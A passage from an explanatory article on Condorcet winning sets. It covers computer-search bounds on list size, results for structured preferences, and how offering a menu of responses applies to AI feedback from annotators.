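| 5 | approaches 33.3% | 46.5% |

With only one option, the share of voters who prefer some alternative can be arbitrarily close to 100%. With two options, that share is at most 75%. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the researchers who proved the result for six options conjectured that the worst known shares are the true limits.

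### Searching by computer

Zilberstein and colleagues tested this conjecture with a computer search for the preferences under which even the best list does as badly as possible. Their program records the share of voters who hold each ranking, so its results apply to any number of voters.

The search found that with at most eight options, some list of three always keeps every outside option at or below 44.4%. When there are no ties, crossing out beaten options already guarantees a list of three for up to 14 options. The search adds results for ties under the stricter definition and measures the margin.

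With six options, up to half of people can prefer the same outside option to both members of the best pair. With seven, that share can reach 52.4%, so seven is the smallest number of options that can require a list of three if the definition accepts a list when the share is exactly half.

A second program treats each option as a kind of response with infinitely many versions, ranked in a circle as in the example with 15 voters. With up to six kinds, the worst case for a list of three was 50%, matching the worst known share. This is only modest evidence for the conjecture, because a counterexample might need more kinds or a different structure. The number of possible rankings grows so quickly that the programs gave no useful results beyond eight options or nine kinds.

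### When preferences have more structure

The limit is lower when voters judge options by distance. De Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026), in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, prove that four options suffice if each voter prefers options closer to their ideal in a plane. Four also suffice for voters who add up the differences in the two dimensions, or who consider only the larger difference. (An earlier version of the proof for these voters claimed that three were enough, but its authors later corrected it.)

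De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that when voters use either of those last two measures, three of the voters' own ideals are always enough, even against an outside option placed anywhere in the plane. This result would apply if each annotator wrote the response they considered ideal and a developer chose the list from those responses.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, a list of two of their ideal responses is enough. Each response on its own lost to some alternative, but if the list contains Ana's ideal and Ben's, only Cleo can prefer anything else, so no alternative can win a majority.

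Two assignments also suffice when a group assigns objects to its members and each person cares only about their own object. Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026) prove this in *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* for people who can rank the objects, though the result allows ties if people are indifferent between some of them. If people cannot compare some objects at all, the number of assignments needed can grow roughly with the square root of the number of people.

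The general guarantee that a list of five is enough assumes that every voter strictly ranks all the options. Kavitha and colleagues' result concerns a special kind of choice, but it shows that without complete rankings there may be no fixed limit on the length of the list. The same problem could arise in AI feedback, where people may be unable to say which of two long responses is better.

### Offering a menu

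The guarantee compares an outside response with whichever listed response each person likes best, so it makes sense only if people can use different responses. Someone who asks for a birthday message or a logo can pick one of five drafts. But a longer list takes more time to read, and if the model picks for the user, it has to predict which response that user would like best.

A list doesn't help when everyone has to accept the same response, such as a group statement or a rule for moderating a forum. It can serve as a shortlist for a later vote, but a majority may prefer a response left off the list to the winner. If the 21 voters chose between A and B, B would win, although a majority prefers C to B. For questions of fact, offering both Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia would satisfy more annotators without making the model's answer better.

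Near-copies cause less trouble here than they do for Borda's rule. Suppose someone adds a copy of y that every voter ranks just below y. If y is on the list, no voter prefers the copy to every response on the list. If y is not on the list, any voter who prefers the copy to every response on the list also prefers y to all of them, and such voters are not a majority. The list therefore remains a Condorcet winning set. Copies can matter if voters disagree about which version is better, as they did in the example with 15 voters.

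The standard also allows a list to leave many people dissatisfied. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 responses that are not on the list. Each person prefers 40 of these responses to everything on the list, and each response appeals to a different group of 40 people. The list still meets the standard because no outside response has a majority.

A Condorcet winning set also does not have to include anything for a minority. When three of five annotators wanted a response in favour of lowering the voting age, that response was the Condorcet winner, so it was a winning set by itself. Adding the balanced response would give all five annotators their first choice, but the definition does not require it.

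A developer who wants to serve smaller groups could lower the threshold from 50% to 20%, so that fewer than 20% of people prefer any one response outside the list to every response on it. In the worst known cases, this takes at least nine responses, and by the formula above, 19 are always enough. A group smaller than 20% might still find nothing it likes on the list.

Song and colleagues object that comparing an outside option only with each voter's favourite on the list is too lenient for long lists. If a conference accepts 20 papers, showing that most reviewers prefer at least one of them to a rejected paper does little to justify the rejection. They propose comparing the outside option with each voter's second favourite on the list, or one further down. When the test uses the second favourite, some elections need a list of at least five options to ensure that no majority prefers an outside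 option, and 19 are always enough. This stricter test would suit a user who wants two good drafts to combine, but comparing with the favourite is right for someone who will use only one.
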